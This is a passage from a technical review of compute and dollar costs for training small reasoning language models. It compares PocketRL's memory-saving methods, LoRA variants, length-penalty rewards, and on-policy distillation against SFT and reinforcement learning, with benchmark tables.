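The standard total is 16 bytes per parameter. Adam, the usual optimizer, uses half of that to store two 32-bit running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (how the loss would change with that weight) and one of the squared gradient. The table leaves out temporary data such as the key-value cache, so the real peak is higher. PocketRL's peak was 22.5 GiB, which fits on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB.

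Most of the saving comes from compressing the gradient. Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector of $k$ numbers by a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. If $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there, the gradient for the weights is

$$
G=\sum_t g_t x_t^{\top}.
$$

Every row of $G$ is a weighted sum of the inputs $x_t$. If the inputs lie mostly along a few directions, the gradient probably does too. Chung and Du therefore choose 128 perpendicular directions that fit the inputs well, collect them as the columns of a matrix $Q$, and store only

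$$
S=GQ=\sum_t g_t\,(Q^{\top}x_t)^{\top}.
$$

The software computes $S$ directly from the shortened inputs $Q^{\top}x_t$, without building $G$. To find $Q$, it samples inputs from the current batch and forms 128 random mixtures of them. The directions in which the inputs vary most also dominate the mixtures. QR factorization, a standard procedure, then turns the mixtures into perpendicular directions.

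Adam's running average of the gradient also shrinks to the size of $S$, and a single number per row replaces the running average of the squared gradient. For a square matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, the optimizer state and $Q$ together take 0.9 million numbers instead of 25.7 million. Multiplying the compressed update by $Q^{\top}$ turns it back into a change to the full weight matrix. The software fits a new $Q$ every eight updates, so over a run the weights can change in far more than 128 directions.

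An earlier method, LoGRA, uses random directions instead. On average, random directions keep a share $r/k$ of the gradient's squared size, where $r$ is the number of directions. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 128 random directions kept 7.3% and the fitted ones kept 45.5%. When Chung and Du used random directions in their method, accuracy on MATH-500 after 500 updates was 55.4% instead of 68.2%.

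Even the fitted directions lose more than half of the gradient by this measure. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with compression, averaging 43.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.1% without it. Chung and Du suggest that compression filters out some of the noise in the rewards. Their main runs all used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each update, so a better-tuned uncompressed run might do as well.

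### Keeping small updates without a 32-bit copy

The master copy exists because 16-bit numbers are too coarse for reinforcement learning's small updates. Near 0.02, neighboring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.00012 apart. With a typical learning rate of 10⁻⁶, one update changes a weight by about 0.000001, so rounding returns the weight to its old value.

PocketRL stores the rounding error in four extra bits per weight, as a count of sixteenths of the gap between neighboring values. In this example, one update is about 13% of a sixteenth, so the software raises the count by one with 13% probability. After about 60 updates, the accumulated change passes half the gap and the weight moves to the next value. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the stored rounding error lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 69% to 61%. Four bits worked about as well as eight bits or a full 32-bit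 copy.

The weights stay in the 16-bit format that sampling uses, so the run doesn't need a separate copy for sampling either.

### What this does to the price

Chung and Du compared PocketRL with five public code bases on the same 100-step workload, with 16 problems per step, eight answers per problem and up to 3,000 tokens per answer. They used average rental prices from late November 2026, which were $0.65 an hour for an RTX 5090 and about $2.80 to $3.30 for an H100, a data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory. For each code base, the table shows the GPU that made the run cheaper.

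| Code base | 1.5B model | 7B model | GPUs for the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketRL | $1.17 | $1.40 | one RTX 5090 |
| TRL | $1.62 | $12.94 | one H100 |
| Oat | $1.95 | $6.42 | two RTX 5090s |
| verl | $2.18 | $12.45 | four RTX 5090s |
| OpenRLHF | $2.33 | $7.58 | two RTX 5090s |
| LoGRA | $2.96 | $7.63 | four RTX 5090s |

The saving is large for the 7-billion-parameter model but modest for the smaller one, which most of the other code bases can also train on one consumer card. The comparison may also favor PocketRL because each code base ran on the fewest GPUs that could complete a step. Several had to keep moving data between the GPU and the computer's main memory, which is slow, and they might have cost less per step with more GPUs.

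Compression explains only part of PocketRL's speed. When Chung and Du added their compression method to TRL, they estimated that a full run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model would take 17.4 hours on an RTX 5090, compared with 9.5 hours in PocketRL. Much of the difference therefore comes from ordinary engineering, such as not having to copy updated weights to separate sampling software.

PocketRL's full 7-billion-parameter run took 7.3 hours for 500 steps on an RTX 5090 and cost $4.71, excluding evaluation, idle time and storage. The trained model averaged 43.0% on the six tests. Six released models that other teams had trained from the same base averaged 42.1%, at estimated costs of $54 to $1,077. Two of those six scored higher than PocketRL's model, at about 45% each, and the cheaper of the two cost an estimated $112. The base model's 13.4% average exaggerates the improvement from training,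 because the base model does poorly when sampled at temperature 1. On MATH-500, it scores 30.2% that way and 50.0% when it always picks the most likely token, while the trained model scores 79.9% with sampling.

Sampling few answers lowers the price even more than the memory savings do. The run sampled 64,000 answers, compared with 9 million in the run by He and colleagues. At the prices Chung and Du found for the A100, 11,500 GPU-hours on the similar A800 would cost roughly $12,000 to $22,000.

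Chung and Du gave an AI agent the goal of training a competitive 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090. The agent found both of PocketRL's memory-saving methods and wrote the original code. Chung and Du then repeated and extended its experiments.

### Eight-bit weights

Storing the weights in eight bits saves more memory, but it works best when the weights stay fixed, because otherwise the software has to round them again after every update. Tran and Yu therefore combine it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Sampling and training share one eight-bit copy of those weights. For a 9-billion-parameter model, just above the range covered here, this reduces the memory used by the weights from 16.7 to 10.2 GiB.

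The sampler and the trainer may then compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so training uses answers from a slightly different model. Using the same eight-bit weights for both removes the largest cause of this mismatch. Most of the remaining mismatch arises because fast sampling software also rounds the data passing between layers. Tran and Yu compared two remedies: leaving that data in 16 bits, and correcting each token's gradient by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2.

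Over nine repeated runs of the 9-billion-parameter model, average accuracy with either remedy was within 0.6 points of 16-bit training. With neither, accuracy was 4.9 points lower, a loss of about half the gain from reinforcement learning. Leaving the data in 16 bits took 1.35 times as many GPU-hours as correcting the gradient, so the correction looks better when GPU time is limited.

Smaller weights can also speed up sampling, since they leave more room for the key-value cache. In the 27-billion-parameter runs, eight-bit weights made room for a cache almost three times as large, and sampling time fell from 434 to 257 seconds per step. A small model on a large GPU has less to gain, because its weights take up little of the memory.

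### LoRA saves memory, not sampling

LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W+AB$. If $W$ is $d \times k$, then $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank of the adapter $AB$. For a square matrix with 1,536 rows and a rank of 32, the adapter has about 98,000 parameters, compared with 2.4 million in the original matrix. Only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer state.

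LoRA also reduces training computation, from $6N$ to about $4N$ operations per token, because it doesn't compute gradients for the original weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on research at Thinking Machines, also says that a well-configured LoRA run can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

Sampling still takes $2N$ operations per token, because generating answers uses the whole model. If sampling takes 70% of the time, cutting the remaining work by a third shortens the run by only 10%. Chung and Du estimated that their 7-billion-parameter run would take 8.1 hours on an H100 with LoRA and 7.6 hours with their method, which updates all the weights. LoRA matched their method's accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but at rank 128 it needed too much memory to train the larger one on an RTX 5090.

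The best-known cheap LoRA run is from *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025), which trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on two L40S GPUs at about $1 per GPU-hour. The best model averaged 50.6% on six mathematics and science tests, up from 41.2% for the starting checkpoint. It cost $9, of which $8 went to training up to the best checkpoint and $1 to evaluating it. Finding that checkpoint requires finishing the pass through the data and testing every checkpoint, which raises the total to $31, more than half of it for evaluation. All the experiments together cost $526.

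LoRA made such modest hardware usable, but the run was cheap mainly because it was short. By the best checkpoint, the model had generated four answers to each of about half of the 7,000 problems, or roughly 14,000 answers in total.

Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA works so quickly because it mostly teaches the model a format for reasoning and doesn't change its knowledge. As evidence, they note that their models peaked early and often got worse with further training. But Dang and Ngo saw a similar decline when they trained all the parameters of the same model with a similar limit on answer length, so the length limit may be the cause instead of LoRA.

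### How large the adapter has to be

Wang and colleagues tried ranks from 4 to 64 and found average scores between 47.0% and 48.9%, with no clear trend. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, found that rank mattered. They trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for less than 24 hours each on one A40, a 48 GB GPU, at about $7.20 per run. The models learned little with rank 8, but with rank 256 two of them improved clearly on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B got worse. Khan and colleagues conclude that cheap training suits general models better than models already trained heavily on mathematics.

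The evidence for this is weak. Their best result is a rise from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model that another team had already trained with reinforcement learning. But He and colleagues measured 40.2% for the same model without further training. The extra training may only have taught the model to finish within a shorter limit, or the 28.9% measurement may have been too low.

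After training, the two general instruction-tuned models scored within 0.1 points of their original results on all nine AIME and AMC23 measures, even though Khan and colleagues report gains on MATH-500. Scores from sampled answers would normally vary more than that if the model had changed, so the final evaluation may not have used the trained weights.

The effect of rank is also easy to confuse with the effect of the learning rate, because the best learning rate can depend on the size of the adapter. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, dealt with this by trying seven learning rates at every size. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix as follows:

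$$
W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.
$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the two strongest directions of the original $W$, and the $P_i$ are small random matrices. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. Layers can share the same $v_i$, so the adapter for a whole model can have as few parameters as the experimenter likes.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

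Morris and colleagues explain this by how much information the model has to store under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so the roughly 90,000 rewards in their GSM8K run carried at most 11 kilobytes. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of the worked answers, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem. Those answers came from outside the model, so SFT on the model's own correct answers might need smaller updates.

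The gain from training 13 parameters may be smaller than it looks. Morris and colleagues also list a starting GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model, taken from another team's evaluation, which would leave a gain of about 3 points. The results on harder tests are more convincing. The model averaged 40.3% on six tests before training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters and 55.2% after training all of them, so training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the full gain.

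Smaller models needed larger adapters. On the same tests, training 16 parameters gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model less than a third of the gain from full training, and training 252 gave it about 80%. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because the Qwen models had already been trained on similar problems.

These tiny adapters do little to reduce the compute or memory needed for training. An ordinary rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, which take up about 50 MB even at 16 bytes each. Shrinking it to 13 parameters therefore saves only about 50 MB, and the whole model still has to generate every answer. Tiny adapters are mainly useful for storing many adapters or sending updates between machines.

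### The cost of using the trained model

Training can also change the length of the model's answers, and therefore the compute needed each time it is used. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of it, on AIME 2024 and GSM-Plus, a collection of altered GSM8K problems. The table also includes a model they trained to adjust the length of its answers to the difficulty of the problem.

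| Model | GSM-Plus: tokens | GSM-Plus: pass@3 | AIME 2024: tokens | AIME 2024: pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 590 | 79.4% | 14,195 | 46.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 1,358 | 85.4% | 8,473 | 58.0% |
| When2Think | 1,052 | 85.7% | 10,236 | 56.0% |

DeepScaleR's training made answers to easy problems more than twice as long and answers to hard problems 40% shorter. Whether it reduces the compute needed to run the model therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard problems the model is given.

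Shim and colleagues give correct answers a bonus that shrinks as they get longer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the bonus is proportional to $\exp(-T\alpha/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the average length of the starting checkpoint's answers to that problem and $\alpha$ is roughly 0.9 times its solve rate. If the checkpoint always solves the problem, shortening an answer from the average length to half that length raises the exponential factor from 0.41 to 0.64. If the checkpoint solves it one time in ten, the factor rises only from 0.91 to 0.96, so the bonus puts little pressure on the model to shorten its answers. The model can also skip the reasoning section and still receive the full bonus if its answer is correct.

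This used 23% fewer tokens than DeepScaleR on GSM-Plus at the same accuracy. But on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR used fewer tokens and scored slightly higher, so the more elaborate reward helped only on the easier problems.

Shorter answers can eventually save as much compute as training used, but only with heavy use. In the run by He and colleagues, answers became about 3,500 tokens shorter. By the estimates above, the whole run took as many operations as generating 160 billion tokens, so the model would have to write about 46 million answers to save that much.

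## Supervised fine-tuning and distillation at the same score

Whether a reinforcement learning run is good value depends on how much another method would cost to reach the same score. That cost depends mostly on where the training answers come from and how much feedback each answer gets.

Training on the student's own answers is slow because the student has to keep generating new ones throughout the run. A teacher is a larger model, but it only has to generate its answers once, and other people can reuse them. Thinking Machines points out that reinforcement learning gives a fixed amount of information per answer, however long the answer is.

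On-policy distillation combines student-written answers with feedback on every token, which makes it the most serious competitor to RLVR on cost.

### How on-policy distillation works

The method minimizes a quantity called the reverse KL divergence at each position in the answer:

$$
\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})-\log\pi_T(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\big]
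$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $x$ is text that the student wrote. "Reverse" means that the average is over the student's text. SFT on a teacher's answers minimizes the forward version, which averages over the teacher's text.

One update has four steps.

1. The student samples rollouts, and the software stores the log-probability of every token.
2. The teacher reads each rollout once and returns its own log-probabilities for the same tokens.
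3. The software subtracts the student's value from the teacher's. The difference is that token's advantage.
4. The optimizer updates the student as in reinforcement learning, except that every token now has its own advantage.

In the cookie problem, if the student writes that a dozen is 10, and gave the "10" a probability of 0.5 where the teacher gives it 0.001, that token's advantage is log(0.001/0.5) = −6.2. A later token with a probability of 0.90 from the student and 0.95 from the teacher gets +0.05. Thinking Machines gives a real example, in which the student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan by doing the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The large penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed from the text before it.

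Scoring takes little compute for a model of the teacher's size, because the text already exists and the teacher can process all of its tokens in parallel. A rollout also doesn't have to reach a final answer to be useful. Code that already includes GRPO's KL penalty needs little change beyond replacing the reference model with the teacher. The method needs no verifier, but without one the student learns to imitate the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

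The teacher can only score what the student samples, so the student must already sometimes produce text close to the teacher's. These runs therefore normally begin with SFT on a teacher's answers.

### What Qwen and DeepSeek found

The best-known cost comparison comes from the Qwen team's Qwen3 technical report. Thinking Machines reproduces its figures for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPQA-Diamond is a test of graduate-level science questions.

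| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning used about 1,400 GPU-hours for each point gained on AIME, while on-policy distillation used about 93. The evidence for this difference in compute is stronger than the evidence for a difference in quality, because the 6.8-point gap between the methods on AIME amounts to two problems and the gap on GPQA-Diamond is only 2 points. The distillation figure also excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

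DeepSeek had earlier made a similar case for off-policy distillation. According to Thinking Machines, direct reinforcement learning brought Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3% on AIME 2024, whereas SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1 brought Qwen2.5-7B to 55.5%. The second run started from a newer model, which may explain some of the gap, but DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison also favored distillation. Here too, the cheaper method depended on expensive reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had used to train the teacher.

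### Where "9 to 30 times cheaper" comes from

Thinking Machines set out to reproduce the Qwen result with its own training service. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 problems from OpenThoughts-3, a public collection with answers by the model QwQ-32B. The resulting model scored 60% on AIME 2024. The company then compared ways of raising that score to 70%.

| Route | AIME 2024 | Teacher operations | Student operations |
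|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 problems (shared start) | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| SFT on 2 million problems | about 70%, extrapolated | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Thinking Machines estimated the SFT result for 2 million problems without running the training. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 problems, the score had risen in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, and Thinking Machines extended that trend. It calls the estimate optimistic for SFT, since the trend might stall. The 70% for on-policy distillation was measured, and took about 150 steps on 77,000 problems, with four answers to each.

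SFT takes about 9 or 30 times as many operations as on-policy distillation, depending on whether the total includes the teacher's work in writing the SFT answers. If the answers already exist, SFT takes only the student's 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, compared with 1.7 × 10²⁰ for on-policy distillation, a ratio of about 9. If the teacher has to write them, the SFT total is 4.9 × 10²¹ and the ratio is about 30. With existing answers, Thinking Machines also estimates a saving of close to 18 times in GPU-hours because the teacher's scoring runs so efficiently, which is the ratio one gets by leaving out the teacher's scoring altogether.

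The teacher and student columns for on-policy distillation are nearly equal because each model uses about 64 billion operations per token. Sampling a token and training on it takes about $8N$ operations for the 8-billion-parameter student, where $N$ is a model's parameter count, and scoring it takes $2N$ for a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The totals imply about 1.3 billion tokens. Thinking Machines actually used the smaller Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better, but calculated the compute as if the teacher had been the 32-billion-parameter model. The real scoring therefore took less compute than the teacher column shows. However, Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the base model that Thinking Machines was training, so the run recovered abilities that the Qwen team had already trained into a model of the same size.

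These ratios also cover only the final improvement from 60% to 70%. The figures for 2 million problems are four times those for 400,000, so they seem to count only the additional 1.6 million. A developer starting from the base model needs the first 400,000 problems on either route. Including them lowers the ratios to about 3.4 if the answers already exist and 4.4 if they don't.

Thinking Machines used the Qwen team's figure of 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning instead of doing its own run. Based on assumptions about how efficiently SFT runs, it judged this to be similar to the compute needed for SFT on 2 million problems. The tenfold saving over reinforcement learning therefore relies on the Qwen team's measurement, while the range of 9 to 30 times compares distillation with an extrapolated SFT run.

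On-policy distillation also suits LoRA better than large-scale SFT does. At rank 32, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after SFT and 6% after on-policy distillation.

### Scoring the answers in advance

Standard on-policy distillation has to keep the teacher loaded on GPUs for the whole run. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) removes this requirement. Before training begins, the student writes one answer to each problem, the teacher scores each answer once, and the software saves the teacher's log-probabilities. The teacher can then be switched off. During training, the software subtracts the student's current log-probabilities from the saved ones.

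The answers then come from the student as it was at the start, so they go out of date as it changes. Wu and colleagues bound the resulting error in the gradient:

$$
\|\nabla J_{\text{on}}-\nabla J_{\text{off}}\|\le G\,\sigma_A\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}
$$

$J_{\text{on}}$ is the objective with fresh answers and $J_{\text{off}}$ the objective with saved answers. $G$ limits how strongly the probability of any one token responds to the parameters, and $\sigma_A$ limits the total size of the scores in an answer. The $\chi^2$ term measures how far the student has moved from the model that wrote the answers. It is zero at the start and stays small if training changes the student only modestly, as Wu and colleagues observed.

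| Student and method | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, fifth release | GPU-hours after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT | 56.7% | 33.8% | |
| with standard on-policy distillation | 65.4% | 44.2% | 72 |
| with Lightning OPD | 68.1% | 42.8% | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT | 63.7% | 44.7% | |
| with standard on-policy distillation | 68.5% | 47.3% | 120 |
| with Lightning OPD | 69.9% | 49.5% | 30 |

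Of the 30 GPU-hours for the larger model, 10 went to writing the answers, 4 to scoring them and 16 to training. The small differences in score between the two versions shouldn't be given much weight, but the fourfold saving is clear. The headline figure of 69.9% "in just 30 GPU hours" needs the same correction as the Thinking Machines ratios, because the model had already reached most of that score after SFT, which the 30 hours don't include.

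With this shortcut, the teacher that scores the answers should be the one that wrote the SFT data. When Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter student on answers by Qwen3-32B and then used QwQ-32B to score, Lightning OPD lost 6.8 points on AIME 2024 and the standard method lost 3.7. With SFT answers by QwQ-32B, the standard method reached 66.5% when QwQ-32B scored and 65.0% when Qwen3-32B did, a gap small enough to be chance. Wu and colleagues note that Thinking Machines had also mixed its teachers. Its run still reached 70%, so a mismatch need not ruin a run with fresh answers, though there is more reason to avoid one with saved answers.

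### Reusing somebody else's reinforcement learning

A developer without a stronger teacher may have access to a smaller model already trained with reinforcement learning. Imitating the smaller model is a bad idea if the student is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the 1.5-billion-parameter model from *JustRL* (He and colleagues). The student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the teacher's 51.3%.

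Their method, Direct-OPD, has the student learn from the change that reinforcement learning made in the small model. It needs that model from before the training, $\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}$, and from after it, $\pi_T$. The reward for each token $v$ that the student considers after the text $s_t$ is

$$
r_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_T(v\mid s_t)}{\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}(v\mid s_t)}.
$$

If the training doubled a token's probability in the small model, the token's reward is log 2, or about 0.7, whatever the student thinks of it. If the training halved the probability, the reward is −0.7. A KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ keeps the student near its own starting checkpoint $\pi_S$. In the ideal case, the student ends up with

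$$
\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_S(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha},
$$

which, for $\alpha=1$, means multiplying the student's probability for each answer by the factor by which training changed it in the small model.

Feng and colleagues justify the reward with a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best possible model has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Taking logarithms shows that the change in log-probability equals the reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant for each problem, so the two checkpoints store the reward. The argument fits their main example only loosely, because He and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and a real run never reaches the best possible model. The experimental results support the method better than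 this argument does.

| Student | AIME 2024 before | After | AIME 2025 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |

The two larger students started above the level the small model reached through training and still improved. Qwen3-1.7B gained a similar amount from a second pair of 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoints, from a different developer's training.

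The run on Qwen3-1.7B took four hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. According to Feng and colleagues, the Polaris project needed 32 A100s for at least a week, over 5,000 GPU-hours, to reach a comparable score by applying reinforcement learning directly to the same model. But the 32-GPU-hour run relies on a result that took He and colleagues about 11,500 GPU-hours to produce. Feng and colleagues also give figures for someone who has to train the small model first. Training for 1,500 steps on 32 A100s took 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, apparently on the same hardware. Training the small model and transferring the result therefore takes about half the compute of training the larger one. The saving approaches a hundredfold or more only when the small model has already been trained.

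Cutting off the student's answers after 2,000 tokens during training helps keep the cost low. After 40 steps, the student trained with a 6,000-token limit averaged 45.6% on the two AIME tests, compared with 48.8% for the 2,000-token limit. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small models' scores become unreliable late in a long answer that neither of them would have written. The best penalty strength also differed between pairs of models, so a new user should expect some additional cost for tuning it.

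### How much data each method needs

SFT needs many full worked answers. DeepSeek used 800,000 and Thinking Machines used 400,000. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training* (2025) finds that the amount of SFT data is the main influence on the best performance a model can reach through SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and that harder examples multiply the effect. This contradicts the popular view that a small, carefully chosen set is enough.

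RLVR needs only questions and final answers. Many of these runs use DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 problems, and the cheap *Tina* run used 7,000. On-policy distillation doesn't need the final answers. Wu and colleagues also used the 17,000 problems and had the student model write one answer to each.

These comparisons make reinforcement learning look as if it needs far less data than it usually does, because most of the small models in them had first gone through SFT on a large set of worked answers. Anyone who starts from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model is using a model already trained on 800,000 answers. In a field where no such model exists, developers may still need to collect worked answers before they start reinforcement learning. Its real advantage is in subjects with many final answers but few good explanations.

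At the other extreme, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained instruction-tuned models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem. In the simplest version, the model wrote one answer per round, and the raw reward of 1 or 0 set the update, with no comparison between answers. Llama-3.2-1B at first solved its one problem, from GSM8K, about 10% of the time, and after around 200 rounds it solved it every time. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from about 2% to about 40%, with a spread of roughly 10 points among five runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained up to 50 points.

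A single school word problem cannot teach a model to do competition mathematics, so the model must have had most of that ability already. The training probably taught it to put its answers in a form that the verifier accepts. Xie and colleagues trained the same Llama model on a full set of MATH problems, with 64 rollouts per problem, and it reached 37%. The evaluations may differ in detail, but training on one problem seems to have improved the model about as much as training on thousands. Large gains by a small instruction-tuned model on a test like this are therefore weak evidence that it learned from its training problems.

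In the same experiment, training on one problem wasn't enough for OLMo-2-1B, which learned to solve that problem but got no better at others. When the chosen problem was so hard that the model solved it less than 5% of the time, accuracy on the test set dropped sharply. Using GRPO's advantage calculation made such a drop less likely but made no difference for problems of moderate difficulty. Four rollouts per round sped up learning on the training problem without improving the test score. A reward of 0 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones made training diverge.

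### When distillation is not the cheaper choice

Distillation takes little compute only if a suitable teacher exists, and a higher score doesn't make a model suitable. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used the *JustRL* model as the student and DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which scores slightly higher, as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. A second run, with the student's own earlier checkpoint as the teacher, was almost indistinguishable from the first. Both teachers had learned from the same data in the same way, so they gave nearly the same scores to the student's text, and the student could learn nothing new from the larger one.

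The same 7-billion-parameter teacher brought only limited gains when the student was the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. A version of the teacher that another team had trained further with reinforcement learning brought much larger gains. The pattern held for Qwen models. The teachers that worked best had therefore been trained with reinforcement learning, and that training also cost money.

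Li and colleagues also found that the teacher and student need to reason in similar ways, which they measured by the overlap between the two models' most likely next tokens. The overlap rose from 72% to 91% in successful runs and stayed flat in failed ones. Two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores produced clearly different results in the same student, and the teacher that produced the better result had the higher overlap at the start. SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation rescued some failing runs but added a training stage.

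The clearest evidence against a general rule comes from *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026). They gave each method the same 17,000 problems, the same number of rollouts and 160 training steps. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained with GRPO, averaged 59.0% on ten mathematics tests. The table shows the students' averages on the same tests.

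| Student | Before | On-policy distillation | GRPO | Distilled RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 56.0% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 31.7% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

Plain GRPO did as well as on-policy distillation or slightly better. The two methods use about the same compute per step, since the teacher replaces GRPO's reference model, though GRPO could have used less without a reference model. Distillation also required an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had already been through a reinforcement learning run, so it took more compute over this project as a whole.

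This doesn't contradict the Qwen team's tenfold saving, because here the teacher scored only about 1.6 points higher than Qwen3-4B did after GRPO alone, so students had little to gain from imitating it. Distillation improved the students quickly at first and then stalled, while GRPO kept improving them slowly. Sampling more answers per problem did not lift the plateau, which suggests that it comes from the imitation objective rather than from noisy feedback. A developer with a small budget might still prefer distillation for its fast start.

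Distilled RL, the method in the last column, keeps the verifier in charge and uses the teacher only to decide which tokens deserve the most credit. For each token of a correct answer, the software computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the teacher's probability to the student's and clips it to between 1/3 and 3, which gives $\bar\rho_t$. It then multiplies the GRPO advantage by

$$
w_t=\frac{\bar\rho_t}{\big(\prod_{s=1}^{L}\bar\rho_s\big)^{1/L}},
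$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer. Dividing by the geometric mean stops the teacher from weakening the whole answer merely because it would have phrased things differently. In an answer of two tokens with ratios of 2 and 0.5, the mean is 1 and the weights stay at 2 and 0.5. If both ratios are 0.5, both weights become 1.

Wrong answers keep their ordinary GRPO penalty. If the weights applied to them too, the tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability would receive the largest penalties, and the student would learn to avoid them. When Wang, Li and colleagues applied the weights to wrong answers as well, the average for Qwen3-4B fell by 8.8 points.

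Qwen3-4B matched its teacher with this method but did not surpass it on average. Whether a teacher limits a student's performance depends on what the student learns from it. Training a student to copy the teacher's probabilities does not push it beyond the teacher. Direct-OPD uses only the direction of change from a small model, and its students finished well above that model.

The length of the teacher's reasoning also matters. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a second teacher with a penalty on long answers. It was as accurate as the first and its answers were about 13% shorter, but Qwen3-4B reached only 56.9% when it learned from this teacher. They think the shorter reasoning leaves out steps that a smaller model needs. Very long answers also cause trouble. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the teacher's scores became less reliable later in an answer, and instability began at the late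 tokens and spread backward. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which small students struggled to copy much stronger reasoners. The most capable model is therefore not necessarily the best teacher, especially for a student with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

Developers without a suitable teacher can try self-distillation, in which the same model is both student and teacher, and the teacher copy sees the solution. But Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that it made five Qwen3 and OLMo models worse at long reasoning. On AIME and a similar competition, avg@16 fell by up to a relative 17%, which would take a model from 60% to 50%.

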